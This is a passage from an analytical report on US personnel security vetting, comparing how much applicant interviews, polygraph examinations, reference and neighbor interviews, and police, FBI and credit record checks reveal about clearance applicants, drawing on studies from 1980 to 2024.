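Even these rates are very high for events that someone in the government had already recorded. The drug tests are the clearest case, because the laboratory sends every positive result to the person's commander, who must report it. Dickerhoof and colleagues call commanders "a critical point of failure" in reporting drug use. The researchers couldn't tell whether commanders had dealt with these cases locally, or whether the unreported events had harmed national security.

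The study is sometimes relevant to applicants, but it doesn't measure their candor. The people studied were already in the system, and about 95 percent were in the military. Security managers should have entered the missing reports, which were often about events that the person could not have hidden. The study therefore doesn't show that 65 percent or more of applicants lie on their questionnaires.

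It does weaken one assumption behind record checks, that an organisation's security files contain what the organisation knows. A new employer that searched only the security database would miss most of these drug tests. Asking the person directly might reveal some of them, particularly if she believes the employer will find out anyway. For people already on staff, the findings also suggest feeding important records into the security system automatically, which Dickerhoof and colleagues recommended the department explore.

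### The price of an interview and the new questionnaire

Interviews cost far more than forms. A 2018 article on the job site ClearanceJobs, by the retired investigator William Henderson, gives the government's prices for investigating people in moderate-risk "public trust" jobs, which involve responsibility but not classified information. The investigation cost $1,550 with a subject interview, which accounted for $1,014, or about two-thirds.

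That year, the government stopped requiring the interview for these jobs. Investigators had been using it to ask 28 questions missing from the old public trust form, so agencies moved the questions to a written supplement. An investigator would still interview the applicant if unfavorable information appeared. Henderson attributed the change to a large backlog of investigations and thought it made sense to put the questions in writing, since applicants had not expected them in the interview. But ClearanceJobs gives no figures on whether people disclosed as much on paper as they had in interviews.

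The Personnel Vetting Questionnaire is to replace the SF-86 and two other forms that the government has used for more than 30 years. According to the Performance Accountability Council, it has simpler questions, is easier to navigate and will eventually fill in some answers from information the government already holds. DCSA began using it in April 2026 for people who update their forms every five years. DCSA collected just over 300 questionnaires in the quarter that ended in June, and the council plans to use the form for all vetting by September 2027.

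Simpler questions could increase disclosure if applicants now leave things out because they misunderstand what the form covers. Investigators might also send back fewer forms. In the same quarter, DCSA rejected 2.9 percent of investigation requests for problems such as incomplete forms or missing fingerprints, and each took an average of 12.5 days to fix. Prefilled answers would save time too, but they might make the form less useful as a test of candor. If the engineer can see which addresses and jobs the government already knows about, she may be less likely to volunteer one that is missing.

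The first 300 forms can't be used to answer these questions, because they come from people already in the system rather than new applicants. A useful test would randomly give similar applicants the old or new form, then compare what they disclosed with what the rest of the investigation found. PERSEREC, which ran most of the earlier studies of this kind, can't run this one because it closed on October 1, 2024, according to *Personnel Security*, from the Defense Department's Office of People Analytics.

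## Polygraph examinations

A polygraph records a person's breathing, blood pressure and sweating while an examiner asks yes-or-no questions. In security screening it works largely as another interview with the subject, although agencies present it as a lie detector. The examiner questions her before and after each recording, and she may admit things she left off her questionnaire. The usefulness of those admissions is a separate matter from how accurately the machine detects lies, and the evidence on each comes from different studies.

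### How an examination works

The Joint Security Commission (1994), which reviewed security practices for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, described three stages of a polygraph examination. Suppose the engineer applies to an agency that requires the test. In the first stage, the pretest interview, the examiner discusses her personal history and every question she will face, and urges her to be completely open about the important ones. If she mentions something minor, the examiner rewords the question to begin "Except for what you have disclosed to me". The interview continues until she can answer every question with a yes or no.

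The examiner makes a short recording of the applicant's bodily reactions and then compares her reactions to "relevant" questions, such as whether she has recently used illegal drugs, with her reactions to "control" questions, such as whether she has ever betrayed someone's trust. In theory, a truthful person reacts more strongly to the control questions, and a person hiding drug use reacts more strongly to the one about drugs. But no bodily reaction is unique to lying, and anxiety about the test can produce the same reactions.

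Afterwards, the examiner asks the examinee to explain any strong reaction to a relevant question. If she admits something, the examiner rewords the question again and repeats the test. The session ends when she stops reacting, when she refuses to go on, or when the examiner decides to bring her back another day. The commission thought the most important product of the examination was more likely to be an admission than a chart reading.

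A counterintelligence polygraph examination covers topics such as espionage, sabotage, mishandling classified information and unauthorized contacts with foreign officials. A "full-scope" examination adds questions about crime, drugs, drinking, finances, mental health and lies on the application. In 1994, only the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) used full-scope examinations to screen applicants. The commission found that the questions about serious crime and recent drug use were much more productive than the other added questions, and it recommended dropping those others.

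### Yield in the 1980 survey

In the DCI Security Committee's survey, 327 of the 5,204 cases (6.3 percent) included a polygraph examination. In the cases that agencies resolved against the subject, the polygraph revealed 93 of the 409 adverse factors and was the only source for 84, or 20 percent of the 409. Ordinary interviews were the only source for about 4 percent. The 84 factors came from at most 70 people, because agencies resolved only 70 of the polygraph cases against the subject.

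Drugs or alcohol accounted for 47 of the 84. This is to be expected from a method that depends on admissions, because people often drink or use drugs in private and leave no record. Only 2 of the polygraph's 93 factors concerned money. Another 20 concerned what the survey called immoral conduct. Across all sources, most factors in that category were for homosexual conduct, which is no longer a reason to deny a clearance, so part of what the polygraph found in 1980 would be irrelevant today.

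On the survey's productivity index, where 1 is average, the polygraph scored about 15 for adverse information of all kinds. It scored nearly 80 for information that no other source gave in cases resolved against the subject. The next highest source on that measure, the subject interview, scored about 2.

These scores exaggerate the polygraph's advantage. The index pools ten agencies, but all 327 polygraph cases came from the CIA. The CIA decided against 35 percent of the people about whom it had adverse information after a polygraph, compared with 17 percent in all the survey's other cases.

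A comparison within the CIA is fairer. The agency found adverse information in 61 percent of its polygraph cases and 21 percent of its other cases. It decided against 21 percent of the people in the polygraph cases and 7 percent of the others. In both groups, it decided against about 35 percent of those with adverse information, so the difference came entirely from finding such information in a larger share of the polygraph cases. A threefold difference is large, but the survey doesn't include the reasons some CIA applicants had no polygraph, and they may have been a different sort of applicant.

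Timing also favored the polygraph. Polygraph examinations usually followed the background investigation, and the working group regarded them as a form of confrontation. The group counted ordinary interviews only if they took place before the investigation and were not held to confront the subject. The index therefore compares a polygraph examiner who could draw on a finished investigation with an interviewer who had little more than a questionnaire. An agency that usually gave the polygraph first was unable to take part in the survey.

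The count of 84 is more impressive in one respect because the polygraph came late. By then, police, employers and acquaintances had usually had a chance to report these problems, and they hadn't.

### The CIA cases in Carney's study

Carney's 1996 study provides some evidence that people tell polygraph examiners things they have not fully disclosed before. Of the 177 cases that the team reviewed a second time, 46 were CIA cases in which the polygraph supplied material evidence. Twenty of those 46 cases (43 percent) ended in denial or resignation, compared with 25 of the other 131 (19 percent).

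The comparison is of limited use because the rule for choosing the 177 cases excluded people who had confessed to an ordinary interviewer but kept those who had confessed to a polygraph examiner. Carney also doesn't report the polygraph's yield across the full sample of 1,028, or how many people took the test and admitted nothing. The 46 cases show that such admissions happen, but they can't be used to calculate a rate.

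Carney also found that the polygraph brought out franker accounts. In denied cases, the problem's severity as disclosed in the polygraph agreed with other sources 88.2 percent of the time, compared with 6.7 percent for subjects' other statements. But the higher figure is probably based on no more than about 20 cases, and the sources were not independent. Carney suggests that investigators used other sources to verify what the polygraph had brought out. Some agreement is unsurprising when investigators already have a confession and know what to look for.

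### How well it detects lies

*The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (National Research Council, 2003) is the standard review of the accuracy of the polygraph itself. An expert committee wrote it after the US Department of Energy began testing employees at its nuclear laboratories. The committee estimated accuracy from 57 studies, all of specific incidents, usually mock crimes in which researchers told some volunteers to commit a "theft" and then lie about it. Only four tried to simulate security screening. The committee found just one field study of real pre-employment screening, and it was flawed.

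The committee concluded that for people untrained in beating the test, polygraphs about specific incidents distinguish lies from truth "well above chance, though well below perfection". It expected screening to be less accurate. A question about a specific incident, such as "Did you take the file home yesterday?", has a clear answer, but a screening question may not. Two employees who once discussed their work too freely at dinner may disagree about whether they have ever revealed classified information, and may react differently when asked.

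Even a much better test would struggle to find spies, because there are so few of them. The committee imagined 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, taking a test with an accuracy index of 0.90. On this scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The index is the probability that a randomly chosen liar will appear more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person. The committee thought 0.90 was better than one could expect from polygraphs in the field. The results depend on how strong a reaction counts as failing:

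| Where the agency sets the threshold | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low enough to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 8,392 |
| High enough to avoid most false alarms | 2 | 39 | 8 | 9,951 |

With the low threshold, 16 percent of the 9,990 loyal employees fail. That is 1,598 people, so only about 1 in 200 of those who fail is a spy. Raising the threshold lets nearly all the loyal employees pass, but it also lets 8 of the 10 spies pass.

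The same test would do much better among criminal suspects. If half of 10,000 suspects were guilty, the test at the low threshold would catch 4,000 of the 5,000 guilty and wrongly flag about 800 innocent people, so 83 percent of those who failed would be guilty. So evidence that the polygraph helps in criminal investigations doesn't show that it works for screening.

Most denials have nothing to do with espionage, which is much rarer than ordinary misconduct. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 applicants are hiding recent drug use, and the test is as accurate as in the committee's example. The low threshold would catch 800 of them, but about 1,440 truthful applicants would also fail, so nearly two-thirds of the failures would still be false alarms. An agency could investigate everyone who failed, but it would make many mistakes if it simply rejected them.

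Agencies seem to prefer the high threshold. The National Research Council cites a Defense Department report on 8,784 counterintelligence examinations, in which 290 people, or 3 percent, reacted significantly or gave substantive information. The committee inferred that most people who posed a serious threat would pass such a test. It was especially worried about security officials who regarded anyone who passed as "cleared". In the high-threshold example, 10 of the 10,000 employees tested are spies, as are 8 of the 9,959 who pass, so passing is weak evidence that an employee is not a spy.

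The committee's example also assumes that spies don't try to beat the test. People can deliberately alter all the reactions the polygraph measures, and in some laboratory studies liars did so well enough to avoid detection. A trained foreign agent has more reason to learn how to do this than an applicant who once used cocaine, so the polygraph is likely to perform worst against the people a security service most wants to find.

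### Admissions without lie detection

Defenders of the polygraph reply that an admission is useful whatever the machine measures. If the engineer tells the examiner that she sold drugs last year, the adjudicator doesn't need to trust the chart. If the examination comes before the background investigation, a disqualifying admission also saves the cost of that investigation. The commission accepted much of this argument and recommended that the CIA and NSA keep the test, even though it found that the test's scientific validity for screening had not been established.

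The agencies' own figures suggest that polygraph examinations bring out a great deal of information. According to an undated NSA report, 2,162 of 3,865 applicants who took a polygraph interview either appeared deceptive or admitted something that needed review, and the agency judged 1,352 of them unqualified. These counts combine admissions with suspicious charts, so some of the 1,352 may have been truthful people with strong reactions. The report also found that the interview revealed far more than the background investigation, particularly about matters that leave no record. The commission cites a 1991 interagency study in which the polygraph brought out derogatory information in 70 percent of the cases that included a polygraph examination.

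Other evidence is anecdotal. The DCI Security Committee (SECOM, 1984) compiled 49 accounts of valuable polygraph results while Congress was considering limits on the test. Such accounts can show that the polygraph sometimes works, but they leave out the failures and false alarms.

The CIA (1993) made a better case in *The Value of the Polygraph in CIA's Personnel Security Program*. In one study, researchers took a random sample of 1991 cases and compared what applicants told the examiner with what they had written on their history forms. Some admitted that they had deliberately withheld or falsified information. In another study, researchers compared the answers about drug use that applicants gave before and after the polygraph. These applicants' urine tests had detected illegal drugs, and the researchers reported "noteworthy differences in candor". The CIA blacked out the percentages in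 both studies before releasing the paper.

Neither of these studies shows that an agency needs the polygraph. An applicant may have confessed because of the machine, or because a skilled interrogator questioned her at length about each topic. The National Research Council found no evidence that people admit more during a real polygraph examination than they would if attached to an inert machine they believed was real. It also found essentially no evidence on whether the polygraph improves predictions beyond what other methods achieve. This lack of evidence does not prove that the real machine adds nothing.

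The 1980 survey gives limited evidence on whether a better interview would be enough. In the polygraph cases, subjects admitted 169 of the 188 adverse items for which adjudicators recorded a response, or 90 percent. They falsified 14 and were not asked about the other 5. In cases where a trained investigator interviewed the subject without a polygraph, subjects admitted 60 percent of the items and were not asked about 26 percent. So polygraph examiners, who went through a set list of questions, missed far fewer topics than these investigators.

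Polygraph cases produced about 52 admissions per 100 people, compared with 15 per 100 after an investigator's interview. Asking more questions would probably close only part of this gap. If the investigators had asked about every item they missed, and subjects had admitted the same share as before, the rate would have risen to about 20 per 100. This estimate is probably too low, because the data don't include, for example, a drug habit that nobody asked about and no other source knew of. The rest of the gap could come from the machine, the confrontation or the kind of people who apply to the CIA.

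A proper experiment would randomly assign similar applicants to a polygraph examination or to an equally long and thorough interview by the same examiners, then compare what they disclosed. In August 1989, a CIA working group proposed related studies, including one comparing what polygraphs and background investigations revealed about the same three issues. It also proposed having examiners reread old charts without knowing the outcomes. Four years later, the agency had carried out none of the group's five main proposals because it lacked money and staff.

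The polygraph's accuracy matters even to defenders who value it only for the admissions it produces. People confess partly because they expect to be caught, so someone who knows how weak the evidence for the test is may say nothing. The commission warned that without proven validity the process "appears more like trickery", and that a practiced liar might pass. It advised agencies to try to resolve concerns independently before disqualifying anyone because of physical reactions alone, and the National Research Council later repeated this advice. US law bars most private employers from screening people with the polygraph, but they can still cover every topic and give applicants several chances to correct their answers, as examiners do.

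## Interviews with references, neighbors, colleagues and former spouses

Investigators also interview friends, neighbors, colleagues, relatives and former spouses, because a subject may find it harder to hide a problem from them than from an investigator. Most of these witnesses have nothing bad to report, and the subject has usually already disclosed any problems the others report. But problems reported by witnesses are unusually common in cases decided against the subject.

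### Finding and questioning witnesses

The engineer's questionnaire leads the investigator to her listed references, colleagues, neighbors and any former husband, who may in turn lead to developed references. Her listed references are a problem because she chose them. ClearanceJobs, in *Security Clearance Sources Your Key to a Speedy Background Investigation* (2019), advises applicants to line up their sources early and tell the investigator where each prefers to meet, such as at work or at home. This saves time, because dealing with sources is often the slowest part, but it also gives the engineer a reason to talk to her references before the investigator does.

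Some agencies in the DCI Security Committee's 1980 survey seem to have preferred witnesses the subject had not picked. They required at least three developed references (at least five in one case) but left listed references to the investigator's judgment. By the time of Carney's 1996 study, the rules required investigators to cover ten years with references and employers, but only five with neighbors.

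Agencies' interview practices varied more than their rules did. The Joint Security Commission found in 1994 that agencies differed in how many people they contacted, how many new leads they followed and whether they allowed telephone interviews, which many officials considered substandard. The yield studies don't capture these differences, because they count each kind of source only once per case.

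The investigator has to establish how each witness knows what they report. A coworker who saw an engineer drinking at her desk has first-hand knowledge. A coworker who only heard about it does not, but may be able to name someone who saw it.

### Knowledge, loyalty and fear

Different witnesses know about different problems. Friends, for example, may notice someone's emotional problems without ever hearing about an arrest. In the cases that agencies resolved against the subject in the DCI Security Committee's survey, adjudicators recorded 28 reports of mental or emotional problems. Schools, neighbors and references supplied 13 of these, and an interview with the subject supplied only 1. The same group of sources supplied just 4 of the 32 reports in the survey's general category for crime.

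Colleagues see how a person behaves at work. In the committee's 1977 pilot, adjudicators named a "key source" for each problem, roughly the source that would have revealed it with the least investigation. Employers and their records were the key source for 76 of 355 problems. Most of these 76 concerned irresponsibility (21), drugs or alcohol (18) or dishonesty (16).

A witness who knows about a problem may keep quiet. A friend may not want the subject to lose her job, and a husband may depend on her salary. Other witnesses may be biased against her. A former husband may exaggerate because he is angry, and an employer may want her gone. The Joint Security Commission heard suggestions that some contractors used the clearance process to weed out employees they considered unsuitable. Investigators sometimes found that a subject's own managers would not recommend her for the clearance their company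 had requested. This is one reason investigators ask whether a witness has a grudge and look for someone else who can confirm the story.

Other witnesses fear the consequences of talking, particularly once they learn that the Privacy Act may let the engineer read what they said. Investigators quoted in the Moynihan Commission's *Personnel Security* (1997), part of its report to Congress on government secrecy, thought the biggest problem with interviewing neighbors was their fear of being sued. Neighbors were also rarely home except in the evenings and on weekends, and many did not want to talk to a stranger, even one with a badge.

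No yield study has measured how much information investigators lose when witnesses hold back. The committee's working group suggested in 1977 that a later study could count the witnesses who asked for confidentiality, but its 1980 survey didn't count them. A low yield for neighbors could therefore mean that they know little, or that they know more than they are willing to tell.

### How often each kind of witness reported a problem

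Carney's study has the most detailed figures on witnesses. Everyone in the sample had issues, so the rates would be much lower among all applicants. The fourth column covers first-hand evidence, which Carney called material information. The last column covers information that the subject had not disclosed, even if another source also gave it.

| Witness | Cases in which investigators contacted the source | Total yield | First-hand evidence | Not disclosed by the subject |
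|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbors | 983 | 10% | 2% | 2.3% (23 cases) |
| Listed references | 928 | 15% | 2% | 3.2% (30) |
| Developed references | 963 | 18% | 3% | 4.2% (40) |
| Supervisors and coworkers | 1,005 | 24% | 9% | 5.6% (56) |
| Relatives | 204 | 53% | 8% | 3.9% (8) |
| Medical professionals | 178 | 60% | 27% | 5.6% (10) |
| Former spouses | 163 | 62% | 21% | 12.3% (20) |

Interviews with former spouses have the highest yield by either measure, which makes sense. Former spouses have seen the subject's drinking, spending and temper firsthand and no longer have much reason to protect her.

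But investigators contacted former spouses in only 163 cases, presumably because most subjects had never divorced, so the 12.3 percent represents just 20 people. Even if the sample had been random, which it wasn't, that result would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 8 to 18 percent. Divorced people may also have more financial or drinking problems than others, in which case any witness would have more to report about them. Supervisors and coworkers revealed undisclosed information in 56 cases, nearly three times as many, because almost everyone has had a job.

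Relatives gave issue information in about half of the 204 cases in which investigators contacted them, but the subject had also disclosed it in all but 8 of those cases. Relatives may have held back out of loyalty, or investigators may have gone to them mainly to confirm something they already knew. Foreign influence, which often means relatives abroad, was the first issue listed in 151 of the study's 1,028 cases, and subjects in the 1980 survey admitted foreign connections more readily than any other kind of problem. Carney doesn't report how investigators decided which relatives to interview, so it is hard to choose between these explanations.

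Medical professionals also mostly confirmed what the subject had disclosed. As with medical records, these interviews were not a standard part of the investigation, so their high total yield does not show what they would yield for applicants in general.

When the other witnesses gave issue information, they were about equally likely to report something the subject had not disclosed. This happened in 21 percent of cases for listed references, 23 percent for neighbors, and 24 percent for both developed references and colleagues. Neighbors therefore had a low yield because they seldom reported issues. Part of the reason may be that investigators asked them about five years instead of ten.

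The figures also only weakly support the idea that developed references are franker than listed ones. Developed references revealed undisclosed information in 40 cases and listed references in 30, out of similar numbers of contacts. This difference could easily be due to chance.

Colleagues gave first-hand evidence in 9 percent of cases, compared with 2 or 3 percent for neighbors and references. Nearly all the undisclosed information they provided came from the previous seven years. With former spouses, investigators had to go back more than seven years in 3 of the 20 cases, perhaps because some of those marriages had ended long before.

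### Fewer reports, but more serious ones

The DCI Security Committee's 1980 survey provides evidence on how often a witness's information appeared in cases that went against the subject, which Carney's yields don't cover. Of the survey's 1,730 adverse items, 579 came from records but not from any witness, and 379 came from witnesses but not from records. Among the 409 items in cases resolved against the subject, more came from witnesses alone (119) than from records alone (90). About 31 percent of the items reported only by witnesses were in cases resolved against the subject, compared with 16 percent of the items found only in records.

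The next table shows the results for each kind of witness, with police checks for comparison. The working group published some of these results as counts and others only as productivity indices, which can be converted to approximate counts.

| Source | Adverse items reported | Items per 100 cases checked | Items in cases resolved against | Of those, items from this source alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
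| Developed references | 293 | 9 | 110 (37.5%) | 14 |
| Supervisors and coworkers | 277 | 6 | 97 (35%) | 25 |
| Teachers and classmates | 40 | 2 | 12 (30%) | 1 |
| Listed references | 75 | 2 | 22 (29.3%) | 0 |
| Residence checks | 81 | 2 | 23 (28.4%) | 3 |
| Police checks | 488 | 10 | 82 (16.8%) | 24 |

Police checks and developed references turned up adverse items at almost the same rate. But for every 1,000 cases checked, developed references turned up about 35 items in cases resolved against the subject, compared with about 16 from police checks. Neighbors and listed references rarely reported anything adverse, but more than a quarter of the items they did report were in cases resolved against the subject.

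The most likely explanation is that witnesses leave out trivial things. A police department sends whatever is in its files, including speeding tickets. A neighbor asked about the engineer's honesty and drinking probably won't mention a speeding ticket, even if he knows about it. A witness who tells a federal investigator something bad has usually decided that it matters.

Investigators' habits could produce the same pattern. When they found something potentially adverse, they extended the investigation to confirm it or put it in perspective, often by finding more people to interview. A subject with a serious problem would then have more developed references in her file than a subject with a minor one, because the seriousness of the problem led investigators to seek more witnesses.

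The agencies also differed in ways that make police checks look less important than they were. Four of the ten agencies accounted for 401 of the 488 police reports. Those four had adverse information about 686 people and decided against only 39 of them, or 6 percent, while the other six agencies decided against 37 percent of such people. Two of the four also ran mostly short investigations, which in this survey used developed references much less often than longer ones did. Much of the gap between 37.5 and 16.8 percent may therefore be because lenient agencies relied on police records while strict ones talked to more people.

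A source can also report serious information that an agency might have learned elsewhere. Developed references reported 110 items in cases resolved against the subject, but they were the only source for just 14 or so of them. Listed references were never the only source of such an item, and in the whole survey they were the only source of about 3 adverse items of any kind. Residence checks, which included housing records as well as neighbors, were the only source of less than 2 percent of items, both overall and in cases resolved against the subject. But colleagues were the only source of about 25 items in cases resolved against the subject, slightly more than the police.

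A source that only confirms what another source reported can still affect the decision. Suppose a former coworker says that the engineer took drugs at work, and the engineer denies it. The adjudicator may hesitate to deny a clearance on one person's word. If a developed reference who has never met the coworker describes the same thing, the allegation becomes much harder to dismiss. That reference counts as adding no unique information, even though the case might have ended differently without him. The survey can't show how often this happened, because adjudicators recorded who reported each item but not whose account convinced them.

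Witnesses also look more valuable as a group than one at a time. If an agency had dropped only its developed references, it would have lost about 14 of the 409 items in cases resolved against the subject. If it had dropped any one of education checks, residence checks or listed references, it would have lost 4 or fewer. These losses add up to about 18 items, but the group as a whole was the only source for 31 or 36, depending on which of the survey's tables one uses. The difference consists of items that more than one kind of witness reported but no source outside the group did, such as something both a neighbor and a developed reference knew. In another comparison, which left out the polygraph, the group alone supplied 42 items.

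These are items, not denials. In the 1977 pilot, a case-by-case comparison showed that no denial depended on this group of sources alone, but the working group didn't repeat the comparison in 1980.

### Whether to keep interviewing neighbors

Reformers in the 1990s focused on interviews with neighbors, which took the most time and money and seemed to produce the least. Officials who ran investigations told the Joint Security Commission that interviewing neighbors at every address was costly and rarely turned up anything significant. In 1994 the commission recommended interviewing them only at the most recent address where the subject had lived for at least six months. It cited no figures on neighbors, so the recommendation seems to have rested on the investigators' experience.

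The Defense Investigative Service, which investigated people for the Defense Department, proposed to stop interviewing neighbors in Top Secret investigations that had found nothing derogatory elsewhere. The Personnel Security Committee's *Meeting Minutes 16 January 1997* (1997) record how other agencies defeated the proposal. The committee, an interagency body, had asked a research group to review studies by PERSEREC, OPM, the CIA, the National Reconnaissance Office and the National Security Agency, and the group concluded that the data did not support the proposal. It was most impressed by OPM's study, which indicated that neighborhood checks had significant value even in cases with no derogatory information.

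At a separate meeting, representatives of OPM, PERSEREC, the Defense Investigative Service and the Department of Energy considered whether neighborhoods differed between active-duty military personnel and civilians, but the OPM and PERSEREC studies had both found no difference. Adjudicators from eight agencies then discussed the proposal. Seven agencies, including the CIA, the Navy and the Justice Department, voted to keep the interviews in every case, and only the Air Force disagreed.

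The adjudicators could have made a good argument against the proposed rule. If investigators interview neighbors only after another source has found a problem, they will miss any problem that only the neighbors have noticed. If the engineer has a clean record, loyal friends and a secret that the neighbors can see, the rule would skip the one interview that could reveal it.

Their evidence is harder to assess because the minutes contain no figures from OPM's study, and the research group complained that the studies did not use the same terms. The adjudicators also had little reason to economize. As the Moynihan Commission noted, the Defense Investigative Service was not allowed to charge the agencies it served, so a Navy adjudicator could vote for more interviews without the Navy having to pay for them.

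The Security Policy Forum, a more senior interagency body, made the final decision. The committee had written that "current available data" did not support dropping neighbor interviews from clean cases. According to the Personnel Security Committee's *Meeting Minutes* (1997) for February, the Forum changed this to "our examination of the issue" before approving the statement with one dissent. The chairman said the late changes did not affect the meaning, but the new wording makes a weaker claim about the evidence. The Forum also called for more research on how well each investigative standard worked. In the meantime, investigators only had to make a reasonable effort to reach neighbors and make up for any gaps in other ways.

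The Moynihan Commission took the opposite view that March. It recommended that the government stop requiring interviews with neighbors and educational references in every investigation, but let officials use them where they expected to learn something. The commission argued that the practice belonged to a time when people spent most of their lives in one place and their neighbors knew them well. Americans now moved more often, cared more about privacy and worried more about being sued.

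The commission also relied on Carney's figures, which support the recommendation less clearly than it suggested. Listed references revealed undisclosed information in 3.2 percent of Carney's cases and neighbors in 2.3 percent, yet the commission placed listed references among the most productive sources and neighbors among the least. The 1980 survey had found listed references less useful than neighbors as a sole source. An agency that drops neighbors because they add too little should probably consider whether listed references also add too little, although it may still need them to find developed references.

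The 1980 survey gives a rough idea of what an agency would lose by dropping residence checks. Agencies made these checks in about 4,965 cases. The checks were the only source of an adverse item about 14 times, or once in every 355 cases. About 3 of those items, or one in every 1,650 cases, were in cases resolved against the subject, and not all 3 would have decided the case. Neighbors probably know less about each other now than they did in 1980, which would make the rate lower still. For most jobs, that is very little to gain from sending an investigator to interview neighbors in every case. It might be worth the expense for a few positions in which one bad decision could do enormous damage.

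## Police, FBI and credit records

Record checks avoid some of the problems with witnesses, such as a neighbor who isn't home or a former husband who holds a grudge. But they work only if someone has recorded the event, sent the record to the office the investigator searches, and is willing to release it. For arrests, these steps fail so often that a search of FBI files misses much of what local police know. With credit reports, the harder problem is interpreting the debts they list.

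### How an arrest reaches the FBI

Suppose the police arrest the engineer after a fight outside a bar. An officer writes a report describing what she did and whether she had a weapon. That report usually stays with the local department, and only a short record of the arrest goes further. Goggins and DeBacco (2024) describe how this record is shared in *Survey of State Criminal History Information Systems, 2022*. The police scan her fingerprints and send them to a state repository, which adds the arrest to her state record. The state sends her fingerprints on to the FBI, which keeps a national index of people arrested for felonies and certain misdemeanors. When a background investigator later submits her fingerprints, a match in the index brings up the record from each state that has one. Fingerprints also confirm that the record is hers more reliably than a name and birth date can.

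A record check can miss an offense if police issue a citation and release the person without taking fingerprints, because the state then has nothing to file and the FBI has nothing to match. In 2022, police routinely did this for misdemeanors in 27 states and for both misdemeanors and felonies in another 16. Only Alabama, Illinois, South Dakota and Texas reported that releasing people without fingerprinting them was not routine.

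A court has to report separately whether it convicted the engineer or dismissed the charge, and the repository has to match that outcome to the right arrest. On average, states had a final outcome on file for 73 percent of all arrests in their databases, and for 65 percent of those from the previous five years. Some of the recent cases were presumably still in court. States ranged from 98 percent in Iowa to 17 percent in Mississippi, which blamed poorly trained court clerks, staff turnover and illegible handwriting, among other things.

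Even the 73 percent figure slightly overstates how complete the records are, because 30 states counted an arrest as complete if it had any final outcome, while 19 required an outcome for every charge. In 11 states, the repository could not link at least a quarter of the outcomes it received to any arrest, and 27 states together had more than 4.2 million outcomes still to enter. These gaps can hurt the engineer as well as the agency. If the court dismissed her case but the state never recorded the dismissal, an investigator will see only the arrest.

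A fingerprint search can therefore miss an arrest in which police took no fingerprints, a misdemeanor outside the FBI's index, or a juvenile offense that the state keeps confidential. It also misses police visits that didn't end in an arrest. If officers came to the engineer's apartment three times because of violent arguments but never arrested her, the local department may have three reports while the state and the FBI have none.

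### Local police compared with the FBI

The DCI Security Committee's 1980 survey shows how large this difference was. The working group sorted the cases by whether police checks, FBI fingerprint searches or both had revealed adverse information:

| Which of the two sources revealed something | All cases with adverse information | Cases resolved against the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Police check only | 272 | 37 |
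| FBI fingerprint search only | 15 | 0 |
| Both | 49 | 4 |
| Neither | 925 | 213 |

"Only" here compares just the two sources, so the subject or a witness may have reported the same information. If the agencies had checked fingerprints but not the police, they would have lost the information in 272 of the 336 cases where either source had any. If they had skipped the fingerprints instead, they would have lost it in 15 cases, none of which went against the subject.

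The table probably covers only the most serious item in each case, since the DCI Security Committee elsewhere lists 11 fingerprint findings in cases resolved against the subject, which is a lot for 4 cases. Counting every item still doesn't make the fingerprint search look much more useful, because it was never the only source of an item in those cases. The whole national agency check, which includes the fingerprint search, was the only source for 7 of the 409 items.

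The most useful part of the national agency check in 1980 was a search of the Defense Department's own files. It turned up 198 adverse items, and 68 of them (34 percent) were in cases resolved against the subject, twice the rate for police checks. Most of the findings were about people at military agencies, and the working group thought they came partly from personnel files. This suggests that an employer should search its own records before paying for outside records.

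Police checks reveal many offenses that adjudicators consider minor. The survey recorded 109 adult misdemeanors, not counting traffic violations, and only 2 of them were in cases resolved against the subject.

What police checks find also depends on who applies. One agency had only 346 of the survey's 5,204 cases but received 193 of the 488 police reports and 49 of the 100 fingerprint findings. Another agency had 507 cases and received no adverse information from either source. The working group suspected that some agencies' jobs required unusual qualifications, which screened out many people with criminal records before they applied. An employer that hires mostly specialists will probably get few findings from police checks.

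By 1996, local checks were still well ahead of the FBI. Everyone in Carney's sample had issues, and the last column counts information that the subject had not disclosed:

| Source | Cases checked | Total yield | Enough to prove the issue | Not disclosed by the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local agencies | 1,001 | 30% | 15% | 3.3% (33 cases) |
| FBI name search | 1,008 | 9% | 1% | 1.2% (12) |
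| FBI fingerprint search | 1,004 | 8% | 2% | 0.7% (7) |
| Financial records | 987 | 29% | 15% | 7.2% (71) |

Local agencies and the FBI differed even more in the quality of their information than in its quantity. Half of the local findings were enough to prove the issue, but most of the FBI's could only support what another source had reported. This may be because a local office can provide full details, while the FBI often has little more than a date and a charge.

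Subjects had already disclosed the issue in 267 of the 300 cases in which local agencies reported one. An employer that stopped checking with the police and relied on applicants to disclose issues could lose many of those disclosures, since the prospect of a police check is one reason to be candid. Neither Carney nor the 1980 survey tested this.

Local checks were also unusually good at finding old problems. Of the 33 undisclosed issues they revealed, 6 were more than seven years old, compared with 2 of the 56 that supervisors and coworkers revealed.

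The FBI searches are still worth running because local checks cover only the places the investigator knows to check. If the engineer leaves a city off her questionnaire, nobody will call that city's police. A fingerprint search covers the whole country, so it could catch an arrest there or one made on vacation. Such arrests may account for some of the 15 cases that only the fingerprint search caught. The search is most useful for identifying which police department to call, but only if someone calls and the department answers.

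### The missing police report on Aaron Alexis

On September 16, 2013, Aaron Alexis, a Navy contractor with a Secret clearance, shot and killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard. The officials who had cleared him five years earlier knew that he had been arrested in Seattle but not that the arrest involved a gun.

In 2004, Aaron Alexis, who later became the Navy Yard gunman, shot out the tires of a construction worker's car with a .45 caliber pistol. He later told police about a "blackout" fueled by anger. According to the Department of Defense's *Internal Review of the Washington Navy Yard Shooting* (2013), a county court dismissed a felony charge of malicious mischief, and the police then referred the case to the city's court on lesser charges, which were also dismissed. The Seattle Police Department's *SPD Melted Down Navy Yard Gunman's Pistol Following 2004 Arrest* (2013) agrees that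 detectives sent the case to the city for misdemeanor charges, but says Alexis was never charged with firing the gun. The two agencies disagreed about the outcome of this case even after a mass shooting, so a clerk matching thousands of outcomes to arrests will surely get some wrong.

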